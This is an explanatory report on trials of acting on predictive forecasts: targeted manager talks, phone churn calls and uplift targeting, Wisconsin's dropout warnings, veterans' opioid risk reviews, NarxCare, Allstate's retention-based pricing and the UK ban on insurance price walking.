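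This supports the explanation, but only modestly. The question about being "down or unproductive" brings up performance, whereas in the trial the researchers chose people by their mood. Someone who has had a bad week may well find it kind when a manager asks about it. Workers in the targeted stores also rated their managers higher than workers in stores without talks did. In Rotman Insights Hub's *The case for randomizing a manager's time and attention*, Liu says that giving attention to people who have recently reported stress "could actually backfire". Nothing in the main results shows that it did, and at worst it helped less.

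Wu and Liu looked for other explanations. Managers in the two groups held about the same number of talks, and research assistants graded the managers' notes as similar in quality. If random talks had worked by making people feel watched, they would probably have come in more often or sold more, but they didn't. The treated stores did not hire different kinds of people, and managers in the comparison stores had not heard about the talks, so resentment there is unlikely to have raised quits.

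A more serious possibility is that the unhappiest workers had already decided to leave and no talk would have kept them. To check this, the researchers looked only at workers with below-average survey scores. Those who had a talk within two weeks of being upset were 3.4 percentage points less likely to quit in a given month. But the trial did not randomly assign timely talks. Someone who resigns three days after a bad week has little time to get one, so workers who stayed were more likely to have had a timely talk. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the unhappiest workers had already decided to leave. If timely talks did reduce quitting, it is unclear why targeting didn't prevent more departures, since it should have reached more upset workers in time.

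The lists may also have been too long and too imprecise to test targeting well. Managers held 8.4 talks per store each week, with no more than two per worker each month, so even the targeted talks must have reached about two in five workers every month. It is also unclear how well the survey answers forecast quitting. Among all workers, those with an average score one point lower had a monthly quit rate only 1.4 percentage points higher, although the difference was 5.3 percentage points among the less happy half. A company with a better forecast might get better results from targeting, or its best forecasts might pick out the people who are hardest to persuade.

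### A letter without any scores

Managers can also reduce quits without a forecast. Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2020, *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance*) ran a trial in a chain of 238 grocery stores in an Eastern European country, where about 6 percent of cashiers quit each month. In September 2015 the chief executive and the head of human resources wrote to 60 randomly chosen store managers, explaining that turnover was expensive. Without offering a bonus or naming anyone, they asked the managers to "do what you can" to reduce it, especially by talking to their employees.

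Quits in those stores fell by a fifth to a quarter compared with the stores that received nothing. The effect lasted nine months, faded, and came back for a shorter time after a reminder. In another 60 stores, managers received only material to pass on to staff about careers in the company, which had little effect.

HP also reported a drop of a quarter, from 20 to 15 percent. HP's managers had the scores, but they also knew that the company wanted them to keep people, and the grocery chain achieved a similar drop with that message alone. The comparison shows that a drop of this size can happen without scores, but not that HP's scores were useless, because the two companies differ in almost every other way.

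Some managers in the grocery trial, however, seem to have used their own knowledge to focus on the employees most likely to leave. The letter also gave them a simple forecast by mentioning that half of those who left did so in their first few months. Independent raters who read notes of interviews with the managers judged that 28 percent of those who had received the letter focused on particular groups of workers, compared with 16 percent of the others. The letter worked better in smaller stores and under managers who had been with the company longer, who probably knew their staff better.

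This fits poorly with the idea that workers resent selective attention. A manager who notices for herself that a new cashier is struggling may talk to him more tactfully than one who works through a list. Friebel and colleagues can't test that, because they did not control whom the managers talked to.

The trial is also a reason to be cautious about estimates such as HP's $300 million. Before it started, the researchers calculated that each resignation cost about 1,470 euros, including 1,220 in profit that stores with more quits seemed to lose. But when quits fell, sales did not rise. Managers spent about 20 more minutes a day on their staff and less time with customers, which may have cancelled out the benefit of more experienced cashiers. The company still saved money on hiring and training, but much less than 1,470 euros for each resignation avoided.

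A later trial in a Chinese spa chain tested a method that takes no manager's time. For 28 weeks, the researchers sent workers two messages a week showing how an anonymous, successful senior colleague had performed in her first month, third month and so on. Attrition among new workers fell by 11 to 12 percent, according to Strategic Management Explorer (2026). This is close to the effect of the random talks, and the method did not require estimating who was about to leave.

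To find out how much the scores help, a company could ask some managers to try to keep their staff, ask others to do the same and give them the scores, and leave the rest alone. Neither HP nor IBM has reported doing this.

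## Trials of acting on a forecast: phone customers, pupils and opioid patients

Phone companies, schools and the US veterans' health service have measured the effects of acting on a forecast more thoroughly than HP or IBM did. Calls from one phone company drove customers away, while calls from another kept some from leaving. In Wisconsin, a score that ranked pupils well by their risk of not graduating had no clear effect on how many graduated. Veterans whose scores made them due for a review of their opioid treatment seem to have died less often, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

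### Calls that drove customers away

Mobile phone companies typically lose 15 to 30 percent of their customers a year, and some try to prevent this by suggesting plans that suit customers better. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, tested this with a South American company whose customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month and paid extra when it ran out. The 64,147 customers in the trial regularly overspent, paying an average of about $113 a month on plans that cost less than $40. Overspending served as a crude forecast of who would leave, because earlier research had linked the two, but the company did not use a forecasting model.

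The researchers randomly chose 54,089 of these customers to get a phone call and did not call the other 10,058. The caller recommended one of the two plans with the highest monthly fees, which would have cost these customers less overall because they would have bought less extra credit. Anyone who switched within a month got a $15 bonus in each of the next three months.

Over those three months, 10.0 percent of the customers chosen for a call left the company, compared with 6.4 percent of the rest. Only 828 people accepted the offer, while the calls drove away about 1,950 who would otherwise have stayed.

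A manager who compared only the customers who accepted with the group without calls could easily have missed this and judged the campaign a success. Of those who accepted, 5.9 percent left, slightly fewer than in the group without calls, but customers who already meant to leave had little reason to accept a new plan. The fair comparison is between everyone chosen for a call and everyone in the group without calls.

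Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. Many customers stay with a company out of habit, and a call about changing plans may prompt them to look at competitors as well. In support of this, 8.2 percent of those who turned the offer down later changed plans within the company, compared with 6.5 percent of those who got no call. The calls may also have drawn attention to how much customers were spending. "It's a wake-up call," Ascarza told Columbia Business School. The researchers did not ask customers why they left, so they could not test either explanation directly.

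Contact alone does not seem to have made people leave, although the evidence comes from texts, which are easier to ignore than calls. In a separate campaign at about the same time, the company texted about 141,000 other customers to offer a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Among those who didn't take up the offer, 0.54 percent left within three months, against 0.41 percent of a comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

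### Calls that kept customers

*Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes a trial in which a large telecommunications company forecast which customers were likely to leave, and researchers randomly chose some of them for a call. Without calls, 17.2 percent left. Putting customers on the list to be called lowered this by 1.9 percentage points, and listing their friends as well lowered it by a further 1.3 points. The researchers suggest that customers were influenced by friends who stayed, either because they compared prices or because they wanted to do the same.

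The two companies called different people, and more of those in the second trial were about to leave, so calls could keep more of them. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, since 83 percent of the customers in the second trial would have stayed anyway, and a badly judged call could have unsettled any of them. The subject of the call may have mattered more. The first company asked people who were staying out of habit to think about their spending and their other options, which was likely to break the habit. Neither trial varied the subject of the call and the choice of customers separately, so this is a guess.

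### Choosing people by uplift

As in the earlier example of the two employees, a call may have more effect on customers at lower risk of leaving. Calling 100 customers whose chance of leaving falls from 60 to 59 percent keeps one extra customer on average, while calling 100 whose chance falls from 20 to 10 percent keeps ten. But companies usually rank customers by their risk of leaving and offer incentives to those at the top, according to Rotterdam School of Management.

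In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) found that the customers at highest risk of leaving are not necessarily the ones an offer will keep, and recommended choosing people by how they respond to the offer. The earlier trial of plan recommendations illustrates the difference between risk and response. Ascarza and colleagues picked out four groups of about 2,565 customers each, based on how much they overspent and how much their spending varied from month to month.

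| Spending from month to month | Overspending | Left without a call | Left when chosen for a call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied a lot | Low | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 points |
| Varied a lot | High | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 points |
| Varied little | High | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 points |
| Varied little | Low | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 points |

Among customers who were not called, the four groups left at similar rates, and the differences could be due to chance. Even an excellent forecast of who would leave would have given the groups about the same scores. But the calls roughly doubled departures in the first two groups and had no clear effect in the other two.

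Ascarza and colleagues conclude that the calls did most harm to customers who were already at high risk of leaving, but the evidence for this is weak. They treat varied or falling spending as signs of risk because earlier studies had linked both to leaving. Among the customers who got no call, however, those with these signs left at almost the same rate as those without them. For example, 6.3 percent of those whose spending was falling left, compared with 6.6 percent of those whose spending was rising.

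A company that wants to choose customers by uplift must first run a trial like this one, and can then call only the types of customer that responded well. The trial needs many customers because uplift is the difference between two uncertain rates. Even with about 2,565 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on each change was 3 to 4 percentage points. A forecast of risk needs only past records, which may be one reason companies still prefer it.

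Uplift also leaves out how much each customer is worth. Keeping one large account may bring in more than keeping several small ones, so the researchers at Rotterdam propose targeting the customers whose retention adds most to profit.

### Wisconsin's warnings about pupils

American schools use forecasts to decide which pupils need help to finish high school. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, absences and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating on time. It also labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department did not tell schools what to do for these pupils, and that nobody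 systematically recorded what schools did.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their graduation outcomes four years later. The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Almost 97 percent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high-risk.

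The scores were poorly calibrated, however, and understated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating, White pupils were given scores of about 35 percent and other pupils about 60 percent. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally and one of the system's aims was to help pupils from disadvantaged groups.

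Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped by comparing pupils whose scores were just on either side of the cut-off for high risk. These pupils are almost identical, but schools are supposed to help those below the cut-off sooner, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label. This method, called regression discontinuity, approximates a randomised trial for pupils near the cut-off.

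Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the high-risk cutoff, those labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, with a margin of error from 2 points less likely to nearly 12 points more likely. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, and the margin of error also included zero. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the gap between a school with a below-average graduation rate and one well above average. The data are compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect.

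The method also doesn't measure effects on pupils far from the line. Most pupils near it graduate anyway, since even among those with the moderate label, 83 percent do. Schools may have done much more or much less for the pupils with the worst scores.

Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have also shown little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, in which about half of the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were often absent in those schools than in the others, but suspensions and low grades did not differ. The schools using the system also found it hard to put into practice. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither lasted long enough to show whether more pupils graduated.

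### Schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as size, average test results and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11 percent each model rated least likely to graduate, the same share that the state labelled high risk.

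Of the pupils the full model picked, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those the school-level model picked. The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate already, then helping the 4,400 or so pupils on either list would produce about 220 more graduates.

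School-level targeting works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so unequal. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of all dropouts. The researchers warn against applying the result to places such as New York City without further study. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigated the system, that school-level warnings are "much more actionable". A state can respond to them with smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't provide to individual pupils.

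The argument assumes that help works equally well for pupils on both lists. The pupils on the school-level list attended more often and had better test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that these pupils may respond better because they are closer to graduating. The opposite is also possible, since a pupil who is failing in a good school may need only a tutor, while one in a poor school may face problems that a tutor can't solve. Wisconsin can't compare the uplift for the two lists without records of whom schools helped and how.

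School-level targeting would also miss about 10 percent of the pupils in the test, even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues expect that staff in these pupils' schools would have more time to notice them, because fewer pupils there are struggling.

Some former pupils told The Markup that they disliked the idea of a high-risk label. Kennise Perry, who thought her own schools had probably considered her high risk, said of such pupils that "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them" (The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023)). The estimates near the cut-off show no sign that the label lowered graduation rates on average, though a small drop is within the margin of error.

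### Veterans with opioid prescriptions

The most thorough medical test of acting on a forecast concerns opioid painkillers. It used scores that predict overdoses and similar harms, which are closely related to relapse but not the same. Someone can relapse without overdosing, and a patient who has never been addicted can overdose on prescribed pills.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, scores patients with the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation, or STORM. It uses medical records, including diagnoses, opioid doses and earlier emergencies, to estimate each patient's chance of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. Clinicians see the score, the reasons for it and a list of recommended precautions. According to the US health-quality agency AHRQ, the model identified nearly twice as many of the patients who later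 came to harm as earlier methods had.

In March 2018 the VHA ordered every medical centre to set up a team of clinicians from different specialties to review the treatment of all patients at "very high" risk, at first those with the top 1 percent of scores. It later extended the order to the top 5 percent. Researchers randomly assigned each of the 140 centres to make this change in either February or August 2019, so they could compare patients with scores between the top 1 and top 5 percent at centres that had and had not yet made it. The trial followed 44,042 of these patients for up to 127 days each.

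| Within 127 days | Reviews not yet required | Reviews required |
|---|---|---|
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Had an overdose, fall, suicide-related event or other recorded harm | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The raw death rates are almost the same. But after the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre and the patients' characteristics, the odds of death were 22 percent lower where the VHA required reviews, with a margin of error from 6 to 35 percent. A trial like this needs some adjustment because the patients in the right-hand column come from later months on average, when death rates may have differed for other reasons. The result therefore depends on whether the researchers adjusted correctly.

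The trial also wasn't set up to test for a change in deaths, which the researchers added as an outcome after it had begun. The planned outcomes were nine kinds of harm, including overdoses, and none clearly changed. The researchers suggest that closer attention may have led clinicians to record more of the harms that occurred, which would hide any improvement, whereas the VHA records every death regardless.

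The effect is also surprisingly large. Odds 22 percent lower mean about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but the order produced only about 26 extra reviews per 100. If the extra reviews alone were responsible, they would have prevented five or six of the roughly seven deaths expected among every 100 patients reviewed. Perhaps teams started with the patients in most danger, or clinicians took more care with anyone rated "very high" risk, even without a formal review. It is also quite possible that the true effect is near the lower end of the margin of error.

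Two later analyses of the same trial suggest that the effect depended on what clinicians did with the prescriptions. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) covered 10,685 long-term opioid patients. Where reviews were required, patients were 11 percentage points less likely to stop receiving opioids and 3.3 points less likely to die. The reviews seem to have kept more patients in treatment, though they could have given clinicians a reason to cut patients off.

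The other analysis covered 28,251 patients who were newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74 percent higher where the VHA required reviews. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not afterwards, the odds were nearly six times as high. The physician Darius Rastegar suggests that clinicians may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, and that newly diagnosed patients may not have had enough support.

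This second result is less reliable than a comparison of everyone in the trial, because a review can lead to a diagnosis. If teams recognised addiction in patients who were especially ill, deaths among the newly diagnosed would rise even if the reviews harmed nobody. The same problem applies to patients whose prescriptions ended, since clinicians may have stopped opioids for the sickest. Still, the finding is a reason to check what happens to the newly diagnosed before extending such reviews.

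The VHA also tested whether the policy worked better with wording about oversight and accountability, randomly assigning the 140 centres to receive a version with or without it. In *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) found no difference in deaths or opioid-related harms between the two groups. Patients at the centres without the oversight wording were more likely to get a review.

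None of these trials shows how much the score contributed. All the patients compared in the VHA trial had high scores, so it tested the requirement to review them. To test the score, the VHA would have to compare these reviews with the same number of reviews of patients chosen some other way, for example by their doctors.

### NarxCare and refused prescriptions

Outside the veterans' system, many American clinicians and pharmacists see a score called NarxCare, sold by the company Bamboo Health. It relies on state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and 52 of the 54 US prescription monitoring programmes have adopted it, according to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*. The overdose score runs from 0 to 999 and, according to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, reflects doses of opioids,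 sedatives and stimulants, overlapping prescriptions, and the number of prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used.

A patient with a serious illness may have good reasons for seeing several prescribers and taking high doses, which tend to raise the score. The VHA ordered a team review for its highest-risk patients, but Bamboo Health can't require anyone to do more than look at the score. A doctor or pharmacist who is short of time may find it easiest to refuse the patient opioids, especially since they could be blamed for an overdose, while a refused patient's pain may go unnoticed.

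In April 2023 an advocacy group, the Center for U.S. Policy, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to treat NarxCare as a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), the group wrote that the software had "altered the practice of medicine" and denied patients treatment they might need. Testing these accusations would require comparing similar patients whose clinicians did and did not see the score.

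Bamboo Health presents NarxCare as an aid to clinicians, who make the decision themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market* quotes the company's website as saying that the product helps them "make more informed prescribing decisions". This description answers the charge that software is making medical decisions, but not the complaint that clinicians refuse care because of a score.

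Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023 because it was "not within the scope" of the petition process. The agency therefore did not rule on whether the score is accurate or safe.

Independent researchers have trouble settling the question because the company keeps its algorithm secret. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (2023) notes that few of the systems proposed for estimating overdose risk have been properly validated. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (2026) describes an attempt to approximate NarxCare's score from the company's published documentation, using California's prescription database and a large commercial set of health records.

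The California data did not include diagnoses, so the researchers trained those models to predict whether a patient would receive medication for opioid use disorder, as a stand-in for having the disorder. In the other dataset, they could use diagnosis codes for a wider range of opioid-related harms. The medication lowers the risk of overdose, so a score that is good at finding patients who will receive it is not necessarily good at finding those in most danger.

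## Insurance: charging more to customers who are not expected to leave

Phone companies forecast which customers will leave so they can try to keep them. An insurer can use the same kind of forecast to charge more to customers who will probably stay anyway, which is called price optimisation. Allstate, a large American insurer, proposed something close to it for Maryland drivers in 2013, and the state rejected the proposal. In the United Kingdom, home and motor insurers charged loyal customers extra until the regulator banned the practice in 2022. Motor insurance then became slightly cheaper on average, but new customers lost much of their discount. Some life insurance prices instead depend on many customers dropping their cover.

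### How a forecast of staying becomes a price

The price of an insurance policy, or premium, has two layers, as *OptiGrad* (2024) explains. The first is the expected cost of the customer's claims, and the second is a commercial margin. Price optimisation changes the margin. If c is the expected cost of covering a customer, p is the price and r(p) is the forecast chance that the customer renews at that price, the insurer's expected profit is

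r(p) × (p − c)

Suppose two drivers each cost $400 a year to cover, and each has a 90 percent chance of renewing at $500. The expected profit on each is 0.9 × $100, or $90. At $550, the first driver's chance of renewing falls to 87 percent and the second's to 50 percent. The expected profit rises to about $130 on the first driver and falls to $75 on the second. An insurer that wants the most profit will charge the first driver $50 more, although both carry the same risk.

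Both drivers had the same chance of leaving at the old price, so a forecast of who will leave would not have separated them. The insurer needs to know how much a higher price changes each person's chance of leaving, which is a form of uplift. Unlike a phone company, which looks for customers whose decision a call will change, the insurer wants those who won't be swayed by a price rise.

People may fail to shop around for reasons other than being content. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave The Markup the example of someone with cancer who has no time to compare policies. *OptiGrad* points out that insurers usually check for unfair treatment only in the first layer, the estimate of risk, so a margin that varies between customers can bring back a bias they had removed.

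Insurers can also use such forecasts to shed less profitable customers. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) calculated the most profitable renewal offers for a portfolio of car policies and found that the offers seemed to encourage these customers to leave.

### Allstate's Maryland plan

In 2013 Allstate told Maryland's insurance regulator that it had a better way of estimating drivers' risk, and that its old prices were wrong for nearly all of its roughly 93,000 customers in the state. It proposed to adjust each premium gradually so that large increases would not drive people away, using "retention models" that estimated how likely a customer was to stay after a price change.

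One model predicted whether a customer would renew after receiving the renewal letter, and another predicted whether a customer would leave partway through a policy. The models used dozens of inputs, including the driver's age, the number of vehicles, the number of past renewals, the current premium and the last three price changes.

The Markup and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, published an analysis of the plan in 2020. They found that customers fell into three groups.

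| Share of customers | Change the new risk estimate called for | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | A reduction, typically of about $150 per half-year | A reduction of at most 0.5%, typically $1.92 |
| 45.5% | An increase, typically of 21.8% | An increase of up to about 5% |
| 2.0% | An increase, usually of $381 or more | An increase of 9.5% to 20% |

Everyone in the last group was already paying at least $1,883.97 every six months, more than twice the median of $860.49. The group had disproportionately many men, people aged 41 to 62, and people in areas where more than three-quarters of residents were not White.

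The journalists called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. The label fits the first group better than it fits customers due for an increase, who were, by Allstate's own estimate, paying too little for their risk. One 42-year-old woman in Baltimore County paid $3,611, should have paid $1,165 more, and would have been charged only $706 more. She had reason to complain that a woman of the same age in the same county, due almost exactly the same increase, would have paid only $86 more, but neither would have paid more than her risk justified.

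Allstate's plan in Maryland would have kept overcharging some customers. One man was paying $6,149.75 when his risk called for $1,795.52, and Allstate proposed to take off $5.83. The reductions that Allstate planned to withhold came to more than $10.5 million in the first six months. Allstate told regulators in Georgia that its rate changes were revenue-neutral. If that was also true in Maryland, the overcharged customers would have been paying to keep other customers' increases small.

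### How the journalists recovered the rule

Insurers usually keep such details secret. The journalists went through hundreds of Allstate filings, and only this one showed the effect on individual customers, because Maryland's regulators had asked for more information than the company first supplied. It listed three prices for each of 92,792 policyholders: the current premium, the premium based on the new risk estimate, and the premium Allstate proposed. It also gave the age and sex of the oldest driver, the area, and the number of years with a previous insurer.

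They began with a regression that predicted the proposed premium from the current premium and the risk-based premium. Each extra dollar of current premium added about 94 cents to the proposed premium, while each extra dollar of risk-based premium added only 12 cents. Allstate's plan therefore kept prices close to what people already paid. The regression fitted almost everyone well, but its predictions were far off for customers with proposed increases above 9.5 percent, all of whom already paid high premiums.

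The journalists then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, on 80 percent of the customers and tested it on the rest. It put 99.69 percent of the test customers in the right group. A rule that put nobody in the large-increase group would have been right about 98 percent of the time, but the tree also identified 356 of the 366 customers with large increases, and only seven of its 363 flags were wrong. Its predictions depended mostly on the current premium and the size of the increase due.

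The rule has about 200 exceptions, mostly people who paid just over the cut-off. The second woman in Baltimore County seems to be one of them. She paid $1,885.32, which was $1.35 over the cut-off, but would have had the small increase.

This analysis shows how Allstate's plan would have changed prices, but not why. The data did not include each customer's forecast chance of staying, so the journalists could not check whether the people with large increases were the least likely to leave. A sharp jump at one premium level is an odd result for a forecast with dozens of inputs. Allstate may have added a simple cap on top of the forecast, but it did not explain the jump.

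### Maryland's refusal and Allstate's reply

Maryland's regulator rejected Allstate's plan in May 2014 because it did not treat customers with similar risks equally. Rich Piazza, chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, objected to a similar Allstate proposal there because it would charge people more if they were unlikely to leave. "That's not cost-based," he told The Markup. Most states require insurers to base premiums on the cost of covering the customer, and at least 18 had issued statements against price optimisation by 2020.

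Even so, the journalists found references to a retention model in Allstate's plans for ten other states. They could not tell whether those models worked the way the Maryland model would have, because the filings lacked data on individual customers.

Allstate called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the Maryland plan had never taken effect. No Maryland driver paid these prices, and the findings can't show that drivers elsewhere did. But Allstate did not point to any error in the statistical analysis, which the journalists had sent it in advance with their code. The company also insisted that it had withdrawn the plan, though Maryland's insurance department said Allstate did so only after receiving the rejection.

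### Lawsuits in Texas and California

Drivers in Texas sued Allstate two months after the investigation came out. They alleged that the company estimated how large a price increase each customer would tolerate before switching insurers, and charged long-standing customers more than new ones for the same cover. Law360's *Allstate Freed From Texas Auto Insurance Class Action* (2024) reported that a federal judge ruled for Allstate in September 2024. An appeal court upheld the ruling on 10 March 2026.

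The drivers lost because of the filed-rate doctrine, which stops customers from challenging in court a rate that a company has filed with its regulator. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Shannon v. Allstate Corporation* (2026), Allstate had filed the resulting rates with the Texas insurance department, which did not disapprove them. The drivers argued that they were challenging a secret model, not the rates, but the court held that any damages would still depend on whether the rates were reasonable. The judges did not decide whether it is fair to charge people more because they are unlikely to leave.

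In a California case that began in 2015 and ended in a settlement, an actuary at the state's insurance department testified that Allstate had given unduly small discounts to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, a group he considered unlikely to shop around. An expert for Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, estimated the overcharge at about $1 billion over a decade, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*. Allstate replied that it had never used price optimisation in California and that the department had approved its plan in 2011.

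In May 2024 a federal court approved a $25 million settlement, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), an announcement by one of the customers' law firms. The case covered more than 1.2 million policyholders, so the payment averages about $20 each before legal fees, or 2.5 percent of the alleged overcharge. The firm also says that Allstate agreed to file a new California plan without price optimisation. The settlement doesn't establish whether the allegation was true.

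### The British rule on renewal prices

In the United Kingdom the practice was common and was known as "price walking", which means raising a customer's price a little at each renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, began studying it in October 2018 after a complaint by the charity Citizens Advice. The FCA found that most firms used complex methods to identify the customers least likely to switch, and considered this when setting prices. Some firms also made it hard to stop a policy from renewing automatically, for instance by accepting cancellations only by phone.

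The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* estimated that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and would have saved £1.2 billion, about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. Insurers wrote more than 45 million home and motor policies that year, so these customers were a minority. Insurers did not keep all of the £1.2 billion as extra profit, because they used some of it to fund cheap deals for other customers.

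Since 1 January 2022, insurers have been barred from quoting renewing customers a higher price than they would quote an equivalent new customer. They must also let customers cancel automatic renewal in at least the same ways that customers can buy a policy. The FCA expected the pricing rule to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance.

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, tested whether this happened. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was assessing its own rule. They collected records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering about a tenth of each firm's customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024. The table shows average prices before and after the rule, not adjusted for inflation.

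| | 2019–2021 | 2022 to March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, existing customers had paid £95.38 more than new ones, and the rule cut the gap to £49.17. Nearly all of the change came from higher prices for new customers, but existing customers also gained because their prices held steady while other prices rose quickly. In motor insurance, the gap grew from £20.76 to £109.19, with new customers paying more. Chan and colleagues consider this a success because long-standing motor customers make fewer claims and had been paying about as much as riskier new customers.

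Insurers' margins still rise somewhat the longer a customer stays, though much less than before. One reason is that the rule lets an insurer charge different margins to different types of customer, as long as new and renewing customers of the same type pay the same. People who compare prices carefully tend to switch insurers, so the customers who remain in a high-margin type can be mostly loyal ones. An insurer may therefore still profit from customers' reluctance to shop around.

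### The effect on overall prices

The table can't isolate the rule's effect on prices, because inflation and the end of the Covid-19 lockdowns also affected them. The rule applied to every insurer at once, so Chan and colleagues had no unaffected insurers to compare against. Instead, they used differences between insurers, some of which had raised prices much more steeply at each renewal than others.

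They sorted policies into groups with the same insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, they used data from before 2022 to measure how much the margin rose with each year a customer stayed. They then compared price changes after the rule between groups with steep rises and groups with little or none. Before the rule, prices in both kinds of group had followed similar trends, which makes the comparison more credible. This is like testing a drug by comparing large doses with small ones when everybody has taken some.

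The rule lowered the average price of a motor insurance policy by £6.63, or slightly more than 1 percent, with an uncertainty range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years the reduction would total about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3 billion. The researchers found no clear effect in home insurance. Either the rule did little there, perhaps because fewer large firms dominate the market, or the method was too weak to detect the change.

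The comparison also assumes that the rule did not affect prices at insurers that had never charged loyal customers extra, but those insurers compete for the same new customers. They may have raised their own prices if their rivals' cheap deals disappeared, and the estimate would then overstate the saving.

Because the records describe policies rather than people, Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the customers who gained were vulnerable people who had struggled to shop around or wealthy ones who had not bothered. The evidence on quality was mixed. Cover limits in home insurance rose, but so did the amount that motor customers must pay towards a claim. Some firms may also have found ways around the rule. An insurer can attract customers to a cheap new brand, raise everyone's price once the brand has grown, and start again with another.

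### Did loyal customers pay for other people's discounts?

One defence of price walking is that insurers did not keep the extra money, because competition forced them to spend it on discounts for new customers. The evaluation largely supports this factual claim. After the ban, new customers' prices rose sharply, while average prices fell only slightly in motor insurance and not detectably in home insurance. Average prices should have fallen much more if insurers had been keeping most of the extra charge.

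The discounts for new customers only partly justify the higher renewal prices. If customers had known that a cheap first year meant more expensive later ones, the arrangement would have resembled paying in instalments. The FCA found that many did not know, and that those who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. Insurers were exploiting customers' inattention, though they were not forcing anyone to stay. The discounts went to people with the time and confidence to switch every year, who are not an obvious group to subsidise. But some of them probably switched because they were short of money, and the ban made their insurance more expensive.

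The practice also had costs that benefited nobody. Customers spent time switching just to avoid the next price increase, and insurers spent money replacing them. Before the ban, the FCA estimated that less switching would save firms and customers between £812 million and £939 million over ten years. There is little sign so far that switching has fallen. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers leaving their insurer went from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and from 39 to 40 percent in motor insurance.

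### Life insurance and customers who drop their cover

In home and motor insurance, customers who stayed with their insurer paid for the discounts given to those who switched, whereas in much of life insurance, customers who drop their policies subsidise those who keep them.

A life insurance policy lapses when the holder stops paying and the cover ends. Many policies charge the same premium every year, although the risk of death rises with age, so holders pay more than their risk justifies at first and less later. Someone who drops out after eight years has paid the extra but never gets the cheaper later years. According to *Lapse-Based Insurance* (Gottlieb and Smetters, 2016), about a quarter of holders of permanent policies, which are meant to last for life, lapse within three years, and 40 percent do within ten.

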